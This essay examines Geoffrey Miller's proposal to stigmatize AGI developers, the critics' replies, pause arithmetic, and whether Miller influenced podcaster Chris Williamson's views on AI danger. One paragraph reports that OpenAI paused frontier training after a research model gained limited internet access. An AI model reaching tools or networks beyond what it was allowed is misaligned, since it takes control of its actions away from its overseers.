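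The exchange shows how easily stigma can attach to something other than its intended target. Palantir is known for applying AI to intelligence and military work, not for racing to build ASI, which is what Miller wants people to condemn. Much of what he held against the industry was its politics, and a company could address that objection by training a chatbot to sound conservative.

Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong commenter who liked the idea of reaching out to conservatives, made a related complaint. Miller had said that AI should not be a partisan issue and then described it as a plot by liberals. Sotala thought liberals might respond by supporting AI because conservatives hated it. Miller answered that good advocates appeal to an audience's existing values, and that he would talk to the left about inequality instead. That is ordinary politics, but it works less well when the speeches are online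 and liberals can read Miller warning conservatives about "our political enemies".

### Would stigma hit the right people?

Miller expects sexbots and layoffs to cause a backlash, but these come from fairly limited systems, while the danger he fears most comes from ASI. One early reader predicted plenty of outrage but doubted it would lead to the precise, worldwide measures needed to slow the most advanced research. Another thought the public would blame the makers of the offensive products, not the respectable labs, which could join in the condemnation.

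Miller has never fully answered this. Oliver Habryka, who disputed the strategy with him on LessWrong, argued that stigma should fall on the people responsible for building AGI and not on everyone associated with it. Miller largely agreed, and wished for better words to separate safe, narrow AI from attempts to build a "Sand God", his name for a worshipped superintelligence made from silicon. He has a personal reason to want the distinction, since he is chief science adviser to Keeper, a start-up that uses narrow AI for matchmaking. But people motivated by job losses may not care which kind of AI caused them.

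A commenter proposed boycotts instead. Far more people use Google and Microsoft products than know an AGI developer, and developers' friends tend to share their optimism, so few would shun the developers. Miller thought it unrealistic to ask hundreds of millions of people to give up Gmail or Windows, though he said boycotts might be a useful addition. The commenter replied that in Miller's own scenario most of humanity already feared extinction, so people would surely build alternatives. Both plans look difficult, since a boycott requires a small sacrifice from a very large number of people and Miller's plan requires a few people to give up a friend or relative.

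### Would it drive away allies?

Miller went furthest in a LessWrong comment, where he urged campaigners to shame everyone who works in the AGI industry. He argued that parents denounce anyone they think is endangering their children, so campaigners who warn of extinction but stay friends with lab employees look insincere. He included safety employees, whom he accused of giving the labs good publicity. After months of shame, he wrote, they should get a chance to redeem themselves by leaving and telling the public what they saw.

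Another commenter was willing to call the work evil but not every person doing it, because condemning them all closes off conversation and makes it harder for someone to change sides gradually. Miller accepted that he was polarizing people. He said that a decade of friendly dialogue had failed and that the time to polarize is while outsiders still have some influence.

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied as one of the people Miller wanted to shame. He doubted the tactic would work, compared it to PETA's campaigns for veganism and said radicals often delay the causes they support. He was angriest about a comparison with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, which other commenters had introduced. His reaction is only one case, and few people admit that shaming would work on them. Still, Barak said he took the risk seriously and read the forum to hear opposing views, so he was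 the sort of insider Miller would need as a whistleblower.

The disagreement is older than that exchange. In May 2023, the same month Miller's essay appeared, another LessWrong writer called for more empathy and "less vilification of OpenAI" in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*. A later critic added that a small movement loses credibility when it calls people evil before most of the public agrees. Miller replied that most of the public already worries about AI, but people don't realize how many others do too. If so, publicizing the polls might accomplish a good deal without insulting anyone.

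### What would a pause cost?

Delaying AI also harms people. A writer at the blog Planned Obsolescence favours moving much more slowly, but took seriously the objection that about 150,000 people die every day, nearly all from causes that sufficiently advanced technology could prevent. If AI systems could do the research that humans do, cures expected in 2200 might come within years.

In *Artificial Superintelligence is not going to magically cure all diseases*, Miller (2026) argued that this misreads the success of chatbots. Chatbots learned language from billions of examples that companies took from the internet, and medicine has no such store of data. In the discussion, he guessed that researchers have perhaps 0.01% of the data they would need to cure ageing. Collecting the rest would require the consent of millions of people. The shortage of data and the slowness of clinical trials are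 good reasons to expect delays, but an AI could still speed up the parts of research that depend on thinking.

Even if Miller is wrong about medicine, a short pause is easy to defend. At 150,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lead to at most 55 million deaths, and that generously assumes ASI would end all death at once. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so the pause would save lives if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. By the same calculation, a century's delay would lead to 5.5 billion deaths and would have to cut the risk by nearly 70 points, which is more than the total risk Miller gave Shapira. He can justify a pause of centuries only by counting future generations, which he does. He regards extinction in 2200 as just as bad as extinction in the next ten years.

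### Has the backlash slowed anything?

Miller's forecast runs until 2043, and he did not expect the wave of unemployment he described before 2028, so nobody can yet call the forecast wrong. He was right that hostility would grow beyond a few specialists. By 2025, senators and Trump's own supporters were attacking the AI companies at a major conservative conference. One man who argued with Miller about the meaning of evil had attended several protests outside the labs and brought his mother.

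Polls give a less dramatic picture than Miller does. In one poll that his critics cited, 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12% disagreed. In his conference speech, Miller said that about a quarter of the public thought ASI could cause extinction this century. People can agree with a pollster without changing their behavior, so neither result shows that they would shun an AI researcher or stop using a chatbot.

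Miller expected a backlash to cut off the AI labs' resources, but those resources are still growing fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth can slow for many reasons as an industry gets bigger, including shortages of factories and electricity, and Epoch's figures give no evidence that stigma was one of them. The labs might still have grown even faster without any stigma.

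In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It has since resumed training its frontier models, now without live internet access. Fear of bad publicity may have made the company more cautious, but a pause that followed a technical incident is weak evidence that stigma slows AI labs.

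## Did Miller change how Williamson talks about AI danger?

Miller may have changed how Williamson talks about AI danger, but no evidence has turned up that he did. Williamson was interested in the dangers of AI several years before he first interviewed Miller, and he named other people when he explained where the interest came from. Still, the two have talked on air for about three hours, so Williamson probably took something from those conversations.

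The best evidence that Miller influenced Williamson would be Williamson crediting him, or repeating an idea that Miller holds and few others do. A change in Williamson's views soon after July 2023 would be weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and many people were changing their minds about AI for other reasons.

### Where Williamson says his interest came from

Williamson gave his fullest account in April 2026, while interviewing Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who now runs a nonprofit on the harms of technology. "I've been interested in AI safety since 2017, 2018," he told Harris, according to the transcript in StationLM's *AI Expert Warns* (2026). "You were a big part of putting me onto that." He then listed the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's research centre at Oxford), Bostrom, the philosopher William MacAskill, the AI theorist Eliezer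 Yudkowsky, the site LessWrong and Scott Alexander, before trailing off. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but the context makes clear that this is Williamson.

Williamson also said that in 2017 he had listened to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. That was a year before he started Modern Wisdom and about five years before Miller came on the show. He had also read Ord's *The Precipice* by August 2021. So he had known the main arguments for years when he announced in February 2022 that he and Miller would dedicate their lives to existential risk.

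Williamson may be remembering this as a little simpler than it was. Harris was known in 2017 for criticizing social media, and he told Williamson that he turned to AI after people inside the labs called him in January 2023. Harris probably got Williamson worrying about technology in general, and Bostrom got him worrying about AI. Williamson said that Harris inspired one of his first episodes, in 2018. The guest was the inventor of the Light Phone, a basic phone meant to be less distracting than a smartphone. Hosts also like to flatter their guests, so if Williamson thanked Miller in the same way in July 2023, that would call for the same caution.

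Miller's absence from the list is weak evidence against his influence, because Williamson was explaining how he first became interested, which happened before he had interviewed Miller. A later influence would not necessarily appear there. Williamson's conversation with Harris is stronger evidence, since they went on to talk for two hours about extinction, unemployment, the labs' motives and a possible pause, all subjects Miller discusses, and Williamson never mentioned him. Williamson may have credited Miller in his newsletter or in an interview he gave to someone else, such as Tucker Carlson, but no such credit has surfaced.

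### Patel, Yudkowsky and Wright

At least four of the 144 episodes Williamson released between August 2025 and July 2026 were about AI, making it a regular subject but not a main one. The first was number 979, with Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his own podcast. Yudkowsky was a guest in October. Searches found no transcript of either conversation, so neither is evidence here of Williamson's views.

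According to the outline in Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), Yudkowsky argued in the second episode that companies grow AI systems without understanding them, and that the first failure with a superhuman one would kill everybody, leaving no chance to try again. He compared the labs to the makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes, who did enormous damage for modest profits after persuading themselves that they were doing no harm. He wanted an international treaty to stop the escalation, and asked voters to press their representatives for it.

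Much of this is close to what Miller says, including the appeal to public pressure. But Yudkowsky had been making the case for many years, and he co-founded the Berkeley institute where Miller lectured in 2017. Williamson named Yudkowsky as an early influence. If Williamson sounds like Miller on extinction, it is most likely because both men learned from the same people. Miller is more pessimistic about the science than Yudkowsky, who thinks researchers could solve alignment if they had unlimited attempts. Miller suspects that it has no solution.

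Robert Wright, the guest in July 2026, presents a similar difficulty, because he brought his own evolutionary view of AI to Modern Wisdom, and it may not reflect Miller's influence. He wrote *The Moral Animal*, a popular book on evolutionary psychology, and sees the training of neural networks as a kind of evolution. According to Summify's *Why The AI Doomers Might Be Right*, he told Williamson that he had come to take the doom scenarios more seriously but was surer that AI would destabilize society, partly through job losses. He favours going more slowly and says rivalry with China makes that hard. Shortform lists cyberattacks and bioweapons among the catastrophes the two men discussed.

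The show notes for these episodes give a rough idea of whether Williamson's attitude changed. In the notes to the 2023 episode with Miller, Williamson asked, "Just how legitimate are the concerns about the future of AI?" Three years later, in the notes for the Wright episode, Modern Wisdom promised to explain "the most legitimate concerns from the AI doomer camp". The later wording implies that some of the concerns are legitimate, but it still refers to the doomers as a camp to which the host does not obviously belong. Show notes are a poor guide to belief, however, and nobody has found a detailed statement of Williamson's views on AI from before 2022 to compare them with.

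### How Williamson sees the danger

The Harris interview is the best source for Williamson's own opinions, because he made arguments as well as asking questions. He takes extinction seriously. He called AI "a strange kind of existential risk" because it might keep making life better until the moment it went wrong, whereas climate change gives warning through smoke and rising seas. He didn't estimate how likely that was. He also wondered whether large language models were reaching their limits and whether AGI would need a different design, but progress during the rest of 2026 did not support those doubts.

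Williamson's idea of a danger without warning signs is hard to reconcile with Miller's forecast of a backlash well before ASI arrives. If Williamson is right that people will mostly enjoy AI until it is too late, campaigners will have much less public anger to draw on.

The two men also disagree about the effect of science fiction films. Miller thinks they have prepared the public to fear AI. Williamson told Harris that they had done the opposite, by teaching people to treat the whole subject as entertainment. He compared this to COVID, which he thinks left people sceptical about how bad a worse pandemic could be. Both effects are possible, and neither man offered data. But if Williamson had absorbed Miller's theory, he would probably have noticed that he was contradicting it.

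On jobs, Harris described what he called the intelligence curse. Countries that live off oil tend to neglect their people because the money comes out of the ground, and a country that lived off data centres might do the same. Miller made nearly the same argument to Shapira in 2025. Williamson reacted as if Harris's point were fairly new, saying that the worry had long been about paperclips. He meant Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Harris was saying that things could go badly even if the AI did as it was told.

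That is weak evidence against a lasting influence. Miller was already warning Keller about mass unemployment, evidently in 2023, and may well have told Williamson something similar that summer. If he did, Williamson either forgot it or pretended not to know it for his listeners' benefit, as interviewers often do.

Williamson's questions about jobs were economic. He asked who would buy the AI companies' products once few people had an income, and whether the economy would stop functioning. Harris admitted that he did not know. Miller worries more about self-respect and about what unemployment does to marriages. Williamson did not raise the effect on marriages, although he has spent years interviewing people about dating.

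### Are the labs wicked or trapped?

Miller blames the people who run the labs, while Williamson mostly blames their incentives. Williamson told Harris that Anthropic, which presents itself as the safety-minded company, has the same incentives as its competitors, and that its public image is "just window dressing on the top of a burning house". He credited Alexander with the joke that Anthropic is the lab most likely to be the Antichrist, because the Antichrist would claim to be on the people's side.

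This is the nearest Williamson came to Miller's moral language, and he got it from somebody else. The argument behind it also differs from Miller's. If every company faces the same pressure, replacing its managers with nicer people would change little, and shaming them might not change much either. Miller could answer that shame is an incentive and that enough of it would change the managers' calculation, a possibility Williamson did not consider.

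Williamson did talk about ridicule, but as something that had happened to the people giving the warnings. He recalled that much of the discussion around *Superintelligence* was advice on how to raise the subject "so that you don't sound like the insane person at Thanksgiving dinner", and that the paperclip example then made people sound insane anyway. Miller wants the people who work at AI labs to be the ones who dread Thanksgiving, which Williamson never suggested.

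Yet Williamson said he needs ChatGPT, though he keeps social media off his main phone. When Harris discussed what ordinary users could do, Williamson said that giving up social media is easy to recommend because people feel bad after two hours of scrolling, but giving up AI would make their lives worse because it helps them mend a car or understand a medical report. Miller also doubts that boycotts would work. But his plan requires people to despise the makers of a product they are glad to have, which is harder than despising a cigarette company after a relative has died of cancer.

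Williamson then mentioned, without being asked, that "OpenAI is a partner on this show" and that he had spoken briefly to Sam Altman twice. He did not explain what the partnership involves, and the advertisements he read during the conversation were for health and sleep products. The partnership evidently did not stop him from inviting Yudkowsky or from giving two hours to a guest who called the race between the labs an existential threat. Still, if Williamson accepted Miller's case for stigma, he would have to start by ending the partnership.

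### Would Williamson support a pause?

Williamson asked Harris whether, if he could coordinate everyone in the world, he would "just put a pause on all model development" until safety research caught up. Harris answered that many of the people building AI would prefer that and that he would defer to them, though he did not want listeners to take him for "some kind of pause or stop person". Williamson pressed Harris on what he would do himself, but did not say whether he supported a pause.

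Most of what Williamson said on the subject was about enforcement. He pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese model developed with far less computing power than its rivals, and guessed that a processor the size of the room might one day be enough to start an AGI. A moratorium would then be very hard to police, because a small group could take an existing model and keep working on it in private. He borrowed Bostrom's question about what would have happened if anyone could make an atomic bomb by microwaving sand. Miller is more optimistic about enforcement because he thinks AI has plenty of chokepoints.

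Williamson also asked how anyone could tell whether a country had signed a moratorium to slow the others down while it continued in secret. Harris replied that inspectors, satellites and seismic sensors had made nuclear agreements possible, though none of that monitoring existed in 1945. He added that the research organization RAND had studied how monitoring might work for AI. Williamson accepted part of this, noting that inspectors could look for the heat and heavy electricity use of large training runs.

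Williamson did not bring up Miller's answer to the problem of cheating, that "whoever builds ASI first loses", although this was the obvious place for it. He came closest earlier, when Harris said that America had beaten China to social media and only harmed itself, and Williamson called this a "pyrrhic victory". But he was summing up Harris's point, and a government that wins a pyrrhic victory survives it, whereas Miller does not expect the winner of a race to ASI to survive.

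Williamson asked Harris the hardest question about a ban, which is whether he would turn the rest of the world into a totalitarian state if the alternative might be the destruction of humanity. Harris recognized the dilemma as one Bostrom had also posed, and he refused both options. Williamson observed that governments almost never give power back. Miller seems more willing to accept that drawback, given the policing he imagines for a ban.

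Williamson seems to have favoured only a political remedy. He reasoned that users enjoy the products, companies profit from them and countries fear falling behind, so all of them have an incentive to continue. "This has to come top down," he concluded, through a movement large enough to cross national borders. A few minutes from the end, he doubted whether government could ever move fast enough, and remarked that people had taken about a century to accept that the Earth goes round the Sun.

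Williamson shares Miller's fear of extinction, his distrust of the labs' good intentions and his view that companies will not stop on their own. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Alexander and Harris taught all three views, and Williamson has acknowledged each of the four by name. Three other ideas would point to Miller in particular: that religions and political tribes could never agree on what an aligned AI should value, that the pause should last for centuries, and that decent people should shun anyone who works on AGI. Williamson raised none of these ideas with Harris.
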